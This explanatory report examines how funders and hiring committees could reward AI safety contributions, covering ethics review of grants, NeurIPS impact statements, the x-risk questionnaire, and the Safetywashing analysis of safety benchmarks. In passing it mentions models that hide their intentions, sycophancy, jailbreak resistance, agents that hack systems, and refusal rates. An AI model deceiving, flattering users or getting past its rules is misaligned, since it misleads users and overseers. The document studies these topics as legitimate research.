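In one case, the new form clearly helped. A team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic. After reading the sample risks, the researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel for help,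 and the panel began developing a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A short course would probably not have been enough, because the researchers needed advice on a problem that experts had not yet solved.

Stanford HAI acknowledges that extra review takes time and expertise but does not estimate how much. With two readers for each proposal, the first year's 41 proposals needed at least 82 readings by academics with other jobs. Magnus has said that the biggest challenge is going from about 40 proposals to 400 or 4,000. With two readers each, 4,000 proposals would need 8,000 readings. Bernstein and colleagues think that staff, postdocs or graduate students could screen the proposals first, so that faculty would not have to read about half of them. Faculty would still have about 4,000 readings to do, plus the correspondence.

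Stanford HAI suggested a cheaper arrangement for NSF, in which one or two reviewers with suitable expertise would join the existing merit panels. They would consider the project's potential to harm society, its plan for detecting harm, and how well qualified the team was to deal with it. Assessing the team's qualifications could give researchers credit for earlier safety work, if reviewers had a fair way to measure a person's safety record. But ethics review, which is a condition of funding at Stanford, would become a scored criterion. Applicants would have to disclose their risks while they were still competing for the money, and some would disclose less.

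### Impact statements at conferences

Machine-learning conferences have tried asking about harm at the end of a project, when researchers submit their papers. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm. It replaced the requirement with a checklist the following year.

Bernstein and colleagues object that such statements come too late. By the time researchers submit a paper, they have collected the data, trained the model and chosen how to evaluate it. They can change how they describe the work or withhold the code, but starting again is rarely practical. Even a grant review can come too late to change these choices. One of the Stanford researchers had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

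Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the 2020 NeurIPS broader impact statements and found that they varied in how specific and certain they were, and in whether they discussed good or bad consequences. The study did not show whether writing the statements changed any research. According to Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI*, the organisation and two research institutes brought together conference organisers and ethics researchers in 2022 to discuss how well the statements were working.

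Conferences can reach researchers whom public funders don't. A company researcher who has never applied for a public grant may still want to publish at NeurIPS, and the conference can ask that researcher the same questions it asks everyone else.

### The delayed American requirement

Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave NSF's director until August 2024 to require grant proposals to cover ethical and societal considerations where these apply. Applicants may describe readily foreseeable risks to society and how they would reduce them, or state that no such risks are apparent. The director must evaluate the answers and let them affect awards "as deemed necessary".

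Congress thus combined a condition with a weak criterion, because applicants have to write something but the director can decide that it makes no difference. Stanford's panel found that researchers often overlook risks, so some applicants would also state in good faith that they could see none.

NSF missed the deadline. On 27 August 2024, about two and a half weeks after the deadline, it published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), which asked the public how to carry out the law. Stanford HAI submitted one of the replies. NSF has since archived the request.

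The obvious place for the requirement is NSF's guide to proposals and awards. NSF had planned a new edition for the 2026 fiscal year but deferred it because of an executive order on federal grants, so applicants kept using the early 2024 edition, with supplements. NSF announced a draft replacement in June 2026 in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It had not adopted the draft by September, when Neely (2026) reported on a federation of biology societies' comments in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*.

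*NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026), by another member of the federation's staff, summarised the draft in July. The main changes include immediate public access to papers, more checks on research security and a review of funding recommendations by senior leaders. The draft also adds research security, export controls and disclosure to the compulsory training in responsible conduct. Cobb does not list the ethics requirement among the changes, although the full draft contains changes that the summary omits. More than two years after the deadline, therefore, the law had had little visible effect on what most applicants must write.

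NSF reviewers already judge each proposal on intellectual merit and on "broader impacts", which means its benefits to society. The second criterion could also cover harms, and Stanford HAI suggested asking about them there. But the National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's policies, has recommended renaming it "Societal Benefits", a name that would not suit a discussion of harm.

The board's survey of NSF staff also suggests that a criterion on harm might carry little weight. Sixty-one per cent of respondents gave more weight to intellectual merit than to broader impacts, and only 5% did the reverse. Nearly all (96%) thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% thought so for broader impacts. Staff will probably find harms harder to judge than benefits, because applicants are eager to describe the benefits of their work but would prefer to play down the harms.

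Reviewers are also becoming scarcer. Monmouth University tells its researchers that NSF reduced the minimum number of outside reviewers for a proposal to two in late 2025. An agency that requires fewer reviewers for the science may be reluctant to recruit more for ethics.

### Ethics checks on European grants

The European Union has much more experience with ethics checks on grants. Under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014–2020, every applicant completed an ethics checklist. If a proposal did well in the scientific evaluation, ethics experts usually examined it before the EU paid any money. They could clear it, clear it with conditions or, very rarely, reject it. Its successor, Horizon Europe, which runs until 2027, has kept this system and added AI to the checklist.

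*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examined proposals from two of the programme's most competitive parts, mostly from 2016–2019. Of the 8,482 proposals in line for funding, 4,936 (58%) received conditional ethics clearance. Applicants had declared about 8,000 ethics issues in those proposals, and experts found about 18,300. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, which included computing, where experts found more than three times as many issues as applicants.

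Buljan and colleagues conclude that many applicants are unaware of the ethics issues in their own research and need better training. The figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the study excluded proposals that the experts had cleared without conditions, and many of those applicants may have identified their issues correctly. Experts may also list minor issues as a precaution. But it would take a great many minor entries to explain the whole gap, and Stanford's panel found much the same in a very different system.

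The European checks covered more than harm to society. The most common issues concerned human participants, personal data, animals and work outside the EU. Experts were especially likely to add issues about work outside the EU and the environment, health and safety. The checklist also included misuse and military applications, which an American ethics board would normally ignore.

In the fellowship and training schemes, researchers could meet over 99% of the conditions after signing the grant agreement, compared with 26% for European Research Council grants. A funder has more influence before it signs, while the applicant is still waiting for the money.

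Many Swedish funders ask applicants to describe the ethical issues in their research and explain why the expected benefits justify the work, according to Stockholm University's *Ethics requirements from funding agencies*. Under the *Framework for research ethics* of the ESRC, a UK social science funder, the ESRC may consider suspending or ending a grant if an ethics committee requires changes so large that the project no longer qualifies for support.

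### Budgets for safety research

The American law also requires NSF to fund research on the societal risks of the work it supports and on ways to reduce them. NSF already had programmes of this kind when it asked for advice in 2024. One of them, Ethical and Responsible Research, helped fund Stanford's review.

Other funders concentrate on AI. The UK AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project in 2025 to support research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended. The philanthropies Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also fund technical safety research. Unlike an ethics condition, their grants can pay people to look for failures full-time.

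Safety research can be dangerous too. The toxicity algorithm could have protected people from harmful chemicals, but its ability to identify those chemicals would also have made it useful to a poisoner. A study of how a model could hide its intentions might help someone build such a model. Safety funders therefore have as much reason as anyone to ask what harm a project could do, who else could use the results, and whether the team should publish all of them. Applicants may be less likely to raise these questions because they think of their work as preventing harm.

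A safety funder also has to decide what counts as good evidence, and experts disagree about this. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Most saw value in studies with human participants, but technical researchers tended to value them less than the others did. Suppose two teams apply to study whether chatbots make people emotionally dependent, one by simulating users with a language model and the other by following real users for six months. Which team gets funded could depend on who is on the panel.

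### Extra work, inconsistent reviewers and empty statements

Bernstein expected researchers to complain about red tape and was surprised by how few did. No interviewee wanted a shorter statement, though one described the last round of questions as "busy work" that would not change the research, and nearly all said they would not have time for a more demanding process. A statement of about a page seems acceptable for applicants. The burden on reviewers is the bigger obstacle, and sorting proposals by risk is the best answer so far, since a proof about sorting algorithms needs less attention than a device that reads brain signals.

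Inconsistent reviewing is harder to deal with. Members of Stanford's first panel disagreed about how tough to be, and at least one wanted to veto several projects that the panel later supported. Bernstein and colleagues say somebody should test whether different panellists would give similar feedback on the same proposal. They think the overall level of concern would be similar, but they have not shown that panellists would worry about the same things.

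A reviewer's misunderstanding does less harm when applicants can respond to it, as they can at Stanford. One panel there asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers replied that living near an ice sheet did not make a community's sea level change more than anyone else's, and the panel dropped the question. In a scored competition, they could have lost the grant over the same misunderstanding. Funders that want to score safety should therefore first find out how often their reviewers agree.

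Some researchers worry more about the panel's power than its consistency. In the survey, 20 of the 26 respondents agreed at least somewhat that it should be able to reject proposals, but in interviews several engineers feared that panels would block research because of speculative harms, or trade scientific merit against social good. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can look for funding elsewhere, though they recognise that this would be much less reassuring if every funder adopted such a panel.

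The most serious objection is that applicants will learn to write what the panel wants to read. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics approval has already become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. Stanford's improvements could make this worse, because applicants who wanted more guidance received a list of common risks with sample solutions, which they can copy or ask a chatbot to adapt. One of the first applicants had warned that the statements could become "template-y".

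Asking applicants to discuss their statement in person would help, because they would find it hard to defend a plan they had not thought about. Dawson and colleagues suggest that funders should also review projects after approval. Stanford's organisers planned to ask for updates in researchers' annual reports, and the American law requires NSF to encourage such updates. A funder could go further and review a few finished projects, chosen at random, each year. It could ask the tutor team for the results of its tests on different groups of students, and withhold the last part of the grant if there were none. It could also compare the outcome with the panel's concerns, which would have been written down beforehand and so could not be influenced by hindsight.

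## Safety contributions in hiring and promotion

The NeuroAI students wanted safety contributions to count in both grant and hiring decisions. A hiring committee that agreed with them would first have to decide what counts as a safety contribution. Unlike a grant panel, it can't check later whether a plan was followed and withhold the last instalment if it wasn't. But it can consider what a candidate has already done, usually from a CV, some letters and an interview.

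### What could count as evidence

Papers are the easiest safety contributions to count. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that peer-reviewed safety research covers many kinds of risk at every stage of an AI system's life, and it recommends treating AI safety as part of the safety of technology in general. On that view, a study of why a diagnostic model fails on older patients counts as much as a study of deceptive models.

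Research published as safety work is less varied. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Almost 94% relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.4% audited a system. A committee that simply counted safety papers would therefore favour a candidate who runs tests on models over one who spent a year in a hospital finding out why nurses ignore an AI system's alarms.

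Evaluations and software tools are also fairly easy to assess, because a committee can ask who uses them and what they have found. For teaching, it can look at course materials and talk to former students. An incident report is useful if it helps somebody else reproduce the fault or prevent the next one. Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist who worked out how to trigger the Therac-25's fatal error, did more for patients than most papers on radiotherapy software, but that work would not have shown up in a publication count.

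Decisions to delay or withhold risky work are the hardest to document. The best evidence is a dated note of what the candidate objected to, what they recommended and what the team did. Candidates from companies may be unable to share such notes, so a committee might have to accept a confidential reference from someone who was there.

A certificate from an ethics or safety course is usually better evidence of attendance than of ability, though its appeal is that anyone can verify it. Even the perfect score that Auckland requires is weak evidence of ability, since students can retake the tests as often as they like.

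### Harm that did not happen

Suppose an engineer persuades her team to hold back a speech decoder because it sometimes produces words the patient did not intend. If the team fixes the fault, nobody learns whether the first version would have hurt anyone. If a colleague releases a faulty decoder and then repairs it over a weekend, people can see both the problem and the fix, and users are grateful. A committee looking for achievements may well prefer the colleague.

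Safety researchers also find it hard to evaluate the impact of their own work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) answered "N/A" to the NeurIPS checklist question about effects on society, partly because "the positive impact of our work is hard to evaluate".

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic theory that when employers reward only what they can measure, people with several tasks move their effort towards the measurable ones. If a university counted safety papers but not incident reports, a postdoc with a free week would have good reason to start another paper instead of reporting a fault in the lab's software. A safety criterion could therefore make a lab less safe if it rewarded the wrong contributions.

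Reviewers can sometimes check what would have happened if withheld software had been released. An independent reviewer could run the withheld decoder on old recordings and count the unintended words. This would show whether the fault was real and how often it occurred, but not how many patients the delay protected. The committee should also ask about objections that turned out to be wrong, since a candidate who never raised a false alarm may have raised very few alarms.

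### Fifteen questions about extreme risk

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own safety papers. It concerns existential risk, or "x-risk", a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Seven of the fifteen questions need written answers, and the other eight are checkboxes.

In the first half, researchers explain how their work is supposed to reduce extreme risk. They name the hazards it affects directly and any contributing factors it affects indirectly, and describe a future situation in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life or otherwise do a great deal of good. Hendrycks and Mazeika included indirect effects because safety engineers have found that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. A researcher can therefore claim credit for better monitoring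 tools, clearer incident reports or a cheaper safety feature.

Four boxes then cover reasons the work might not matter. Researchers tick the first if the results are fragile or untested on leading models, the second if no practical system is ever likely to do the task much better than people, the third if the method depends on human reliability, and the fourth if the method reduces performance so much that competitive companies would be reluctant to use it.

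The second half covers the balance between safety and general capability. A method can raise a safety score by making the whole model more capable, which can help it avoid more mistakes but also let it do more damage. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than capability, then argue the other side by describing how it could bring the dangers closer. The remaining boxes cover signs that the work is ordinary capabilities research, such as progress on reasoning or planning, and the last question gives researchers space to note doubts.

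Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for five papers as examples. One paper introduced a form of adversarial training, in which an image classifier learns from pictures slightly altered to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked the box for competitive pressure because the method makes the classifier less accurate on normal pictures and more expensive to train. The loss of accuracy also supported their argument, in the second half of the form, that the method doesn't advance general capability. A method can therefore clearly contribute to safety even if companies have little wish to adopt it.

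Another example was Hendrycks and Mazeika's own paper on text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. They admitted that they had made a popular software library more efficient so the experiments would run in a reasonable time, and that this helped capabilities research a little. The questionnaire relies on this kind of candour, but people may be less candid when a job depends on their answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not turn the answers into a score, and they warned that no single answer is enough to decide whether a project reduces existential risk.

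A hiring committee could use the questionnaire to prepare for an interview. The candidate would complete it for their best paper, and an interviewer who knew the field would challenge one of the claims. Written answers help because the candidate can't change the story for each listener. Without the interview, the answers are much less useful, because a researcher with enough imagination or a chatbot can describe a scenario in which almost any project prevents a catastrophe.

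The questionnaire also covers only extreme risk. A researcher who had made a speech decoder safe for paralysed patients would struggle to answer the first half, even though the work was about safety. For most jobs, the committee would have to ask about the hazards relevant to the post instead of existential risk.

Later in 2022, a NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety offered money for this kind of analysis. According to Dan H's announcement, the organisers set aside $50,000 for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, and the same amount for the best papers. But explaining a danger is much easier than reducing it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on AI agents that can hack into computer systems. Researchers recognised that others could misuse the work in 57% of the papers, but reported concrete countermeasures in only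 15%. A committee that gave credit for expressing concern would have rewarded many researchers who reported no concrete countermeasures.

### Testing the safety tests

Hendrycks and Mazeika were also part of a larger team that tried to replace such explanations with measurements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, simply rise as models become more capable. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise the better score as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

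They began by giving each model a capability score. They collected results from 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one test and each w is that test's weight. Tests that separate the models well get more weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

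Next, they scored the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. If five models rank in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9.

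Pairs of general capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
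| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user wants | −0.67 |
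| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely tracked models' general capability. It recommends reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and concentrating on problems that more capable models will not solve anyway.

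Even the choice of formula can matter. On the same language test, two common measures of calibration (whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time) had correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20. The first, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy, so a candidate could truthfully report a better score just by switching to a stronger model.

The correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability across models helps assess the benchmark, but it doesn't show whether a particular researcher has contributed to safety. If a candidate raised one model's TruthfulQA score without changing its general capability, the improvement did not come from capability, even if the two are closely correlated across other models. A committee should therefore ask for safety and capability results on the same model before and after the candidate's work. Ren and colleagues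 accept that such controls work but say that later researchers often drop them. A low correlation doesn't prove much either, because a badly designed benchmark can also have one.

The results depend on which models the researchers include. A reader of the team's summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. Somebody could also lower the correlation by choosing models with extra safeguards. A member of the team replied that the correlations were a practical starting point and might not hold for later models.

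Later work supports the worry about benchmarks and shows how unstable the correlations can be. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. Two of the benchmarks seemed to conflict after seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but after 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven models from the 18, about a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a strong correlation that a candidate reports from a few models may be due to chance.

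One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. About 53% of the records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that the model catches and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, because it catches every unsafe record and 53% of its verdicts are correct. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

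Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It ranked last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's main score does not distinguish between an agent that refuses a harmful task and one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe. A CV that mentions only one of these results could mislead even if it is accurate.

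*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks researchers already know about, 79% rely on pass or fail rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish harms by severity. The paper also shows that a pass rate can mislead because it leaves out how often people make each kind of request. One model refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 95% of hateful ones. Because hateful requests were also more common, Yu and colleagues estimate that about 70 in every million queries would be hateful requests that got through, compared with about 10 for requests about self-harm.

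### Neuroscientists' contributions

A safety criterion written for AI researchers could easily overlook neuroscientists. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Researchers could copy whatever makes animal vision hard to fool, train AI partly on brain recordings, or work out what the brain learns to seek and avoid. They could build detailed simulations of brains, put simulated brains in virtual bodies, scale up existing models of human reasoning, or train AI through stages that resemble evolution. They could also use neuroscience methods to study what goes on inside AI models.

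Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. They also say that many of the proposals are at a very early stage and that detailed brain simulation is probably many years away. A hiring committee can credit a neuroscientist for a smaller result that somebody has tested, but not for the safety that a simulated brain might eventually bring.

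If a candidate says that training an image classifier on recordings from the visual cortex makes it more robust, Ren and colleagues' results are a reason to ask which test the candidate used. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, so an improvement there may only mean that the classifier has become better at recognising things. The correlation was −0.42 for resistance to pictures altered by an attacker, so an improvement on that test is more likely to be a separate gain in safety. The candidate should also have compared the same classifier trained with and without the brain data.

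For researchers who work on implants or robots, safety has more to do with the device. Fellous and colleagues list the design of certifiably safe robots as an open question in NeuroAI. Someone who builds an alarm that detects when an electrode has moved, or an off switch that a paralysed patient can operate, has made a safety contribution even if they don't know the vocabulary of AI alignment.

### Weights and rating errors

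Once a committee has decided what counts, it has to decide how much it counts. Imagine two candidates for a research post. A scores 9 out of 10 for technical work and 3 for safety, and B scores 7 and 8. If safety carries a share w of the total weight, their scores are

A = 9(1 − w) + 3w = 9 − 6w

B = 7(1 − w) + 8w = 7 + w

B overtakes A when 7 + w > 9 − 6w, or when w exceeds 2/7 (about 29%). A department that gave safety a weight of 10% would still rank A well ahead of B, despite the large difference between their safety records.

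At a weight of 30%, B wins by 7.3 to 7.2. If a rater had given B 7 for safety instead of 8, B would have scored 7.0 and A would have got the job. A drop of only a third of a point would have tied them, and few people could explain the difference between a safety score of 8 and one of 7⅔. Technical scores affect the total even more at this weight, but committees have had far more practice at giving them.

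Even several raters will often put candidates this close in the wrong order. Suppose each rater's safety scores are right on average but typically miss by about a point (a standard deviation of 1), and the technical scores are exact. One rater would put A and B in the wrong order about 41% of the time. Averaging scores from four independent raters would reduce this to about 32%, and from nine to about 24%. If the raters all trained in the same lab and share its prejudices, their errors will be similar and averaging will remove much less of the error.

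The committee would do better to treat such a result as a tie and look for more evidence, perhaps by giving both candidates the same practical task. It could also set a minimum safety score instead of weighting safety against other criteria. If the job includes deciding when a medical device is ready for patients, a safety score of 3 is a good reason to reject A, even if A's technical work is brilliant. For a post in pure theory, the same minimum would exclude good people for little benefit.

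### What institutions have tried

Universities have tried before to reward contributions that a publication list leaves out. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which journal editors and publishers drew up in 2012, calls on institutions to stop judging researchers by the journals they publish in. Almost 2,900 organisations had signed it by June 2023, according to *The SCOPE framework*.

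*The Hong Kong Principles for assessing researchers* (Moher, Bouter and colleagues, 2020) asks institutions to reward the behaviour that makes research trustworthy. The five principles are to assess responsible practices, value complete reporting, reward open science, recognise a broad range of research activities, and give credit for other essential tasks such as peer review and mentoring. *What Research Institutions Can Do to Foster Research Integrity* says the principles are meant to remove "perverse incentives" in career advancement, where the focus on publications and citations gives researchers the impression that nothing else really matters.

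The five Hong Kong Principles do not include safety, although incident reports and safety tools would fit under the principle that covers a broad range of activities. They do not include diversity either, which Labib and Evans criticised in *Gender, diversity, and the responsible assessment of researchers* (2021). In *Incorporating equity, diversity, and inclusiveness into the Hong Kong Principles* (2021), Moher and colleagues agreed that diversity was important but said it had not been their main focus. People who care about safety could make a similar complaint, but a set of principles that tried to satisfy everyone would soon be too long to use. Signatures and endorsements show that institutions like the principles, but not that committees now choose different people or that those people do more trustworthy research.

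Narrative CVs are a more practical change. Researchers describe their contributions in prose instead of listing papers and grants, so they have room to explain a decision to delay a release. The format is partly a revival, since academic CVs were more narrative until the 1980s, according to *Abstracts from the International Conference Diversity Interventions 2022* (2023). Funders have led its adoption, and universities have been considering it for recruitment and promotion.

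Little is known about whether narrative CVs lead to better choices. *What goes in a funder's Narrative CV?* found that few funders require them and that there is little information on how reviewers evaluate them. At a 2023 workshop described in *Are Narrative CVs contributing towards shifting research culture?*, one participant said the format had helped promote people who would otherwise have been unlikely to get the chance. Others reported negative effects. *Generative AI can and should accelerate research evaluation reform* warns that the format favours people who have learnt to promote themselves in fluent English, and that AI can make a modest contribution sound impressive. It recommends giving more weight to letters from people affected by the researcher's work, such as those they have mentored. For a safety contribution, the letter might come from an engineer who received the researcher's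 fault report.

Diversity statements are a less encouraging precedent. Many American universities began asking applicants for academic jobs to describe what they had done, or would do, for diversity and inclusion. In 2018–19, a group of life-science departments at the University of California, Berkeley, used the statements as a first filter. Of the 893 applicants who met the basic qualifications, only 214 had the rest of their applications considered. Critics compared the statements to political loyalty oaths. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped requiring them in 2024, and the University of California followed in 2025. Berkeley's figures show that such a statement can decide who gets a job, but not that applicants with high-scoring statements went on to do more for their students.

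Microsoft made a similar change for security, which is closer to AI safety. In 2024, a US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate and blamed its avoidable errors for an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read US officials' email. Microsoft then tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and added security to every employee's performance review, so neglecting it could affect promotions and bonuses.

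Microsoft's employees have an obvious reason to take the new review seriously, but its effect is hard to measure. A rise in reported flaws could mean that the software got worse or that more people were looking for flaws. Microsoft also made many other security changes at the same time. A company could learn more by introducing such a review in some divisions a year before others, then having outsiders attack the products of both groups.

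Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers have listed caring about the societal impacts of one's work as a sign of a good candidate. This criterion is about attitude, and an applicant can meet it with a well-written paragraph. Employers already ask for safety experience when hiring for specialist safety jobs, so the NeuroAI students' proposal would matter most for other jobs.

Companies may soon create more of the specialist jobs. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so anyone hiring for a new team in December has to choose its members before knowing what standards it will work to. Moving existing employees to a team with a new name would also be quicker than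 recruiting. To tell such a team from a newly recruited one, an outsider would need to know what authority it has.

### Gaming, ideology and connections

Critics can fairly say that applicants will game any safety criterion. Ren and colleagues already see researchers presenting capabilities work as safety work to please funders, and AI makes gaming easier. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models a job market in which candidates can use AI to produce a great deal of work without understanding it. A long list of safety papers may therefore soon be poor evidence that an applicant understands the work. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), which models the market for research assistants, recommends that applicants disclose how they used AI and that employers give somewhat more weight to original work.

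A structured work sample would be harder to fake. A committee could adapt the planted-fault exam for students by giving every finalist half a day with the same small model and a short description of where a hospital wants to use it. Candidates would look for the faults and decide which were serious enough to delay the release. They could use AI tools, as they would in the job, but would have to defend their decisions without help. Two raters would score the answers separately, using a marking scheme written in advance, and wouldn't discuss them with anyone until they had finished scoring.

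General research on hiring gives this approach some support. In a 2022 reanalysis of decades of studies, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that work-sample scores correlate at about 0.33 with later job performance. The figure was 0.42 for interviews in which everyone gets the same questions and marking scheme, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. These correlations are modest and come mostly from ordinary jobs, in which a supervisor can see whether someone is doing well. In safety work, the supervisor also has to judge harm that did not happen. A half-day exercise is also a lot to ask of applicants with young children or heavy teaching loads, so a committee should give it only to finalists and pay them for it.

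The objection about ideology is more serious, as the history of diversity statements suggests. If a committee used Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire unchanged, a candidate who thought existential risk was nonsense would have to pretend otherwise or lose marks, even though they might be excellent at finding faults in medical software. Committees can avoid much of this problem by asking about candidates' work and skills rather than their beliefs. For example, they can test whether a candidate finds a planted fault, which doesn't depend on the candidate's views about superintelligence.

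Choosing the faults would still involve some judgement about values, and specialists in AI safety and AI ethics would probably choose different faults. The fairest solution is probably to choose faults from the work of the post and publish the categories in the job advertisement. Applicants could then prepare, and outsiders could complain if the categories had nothing to do with the job.

The advantage of being well connected is harder to remove. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety research because it came from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller found that the links between the safety and ethics communities are fragile, so a candidate from one may have nobody to vouch for them in the other. People at leading companies can also test models that outsiders cannot access. A neuroscientist in a small department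 might find a dangerous fault in an implant but have no recognised safety researcher to write a letter about it.

Raters could score the work samples without seeing candidates' names, and at least one rater could come from outside the candidate's field. The committee could also ask for one safety contribution instead of a list, with evidence that a stranger could check. This would help a neuroscientist with one good fault report, but not an applicant whose name appears on thirty papers because of where they worked.
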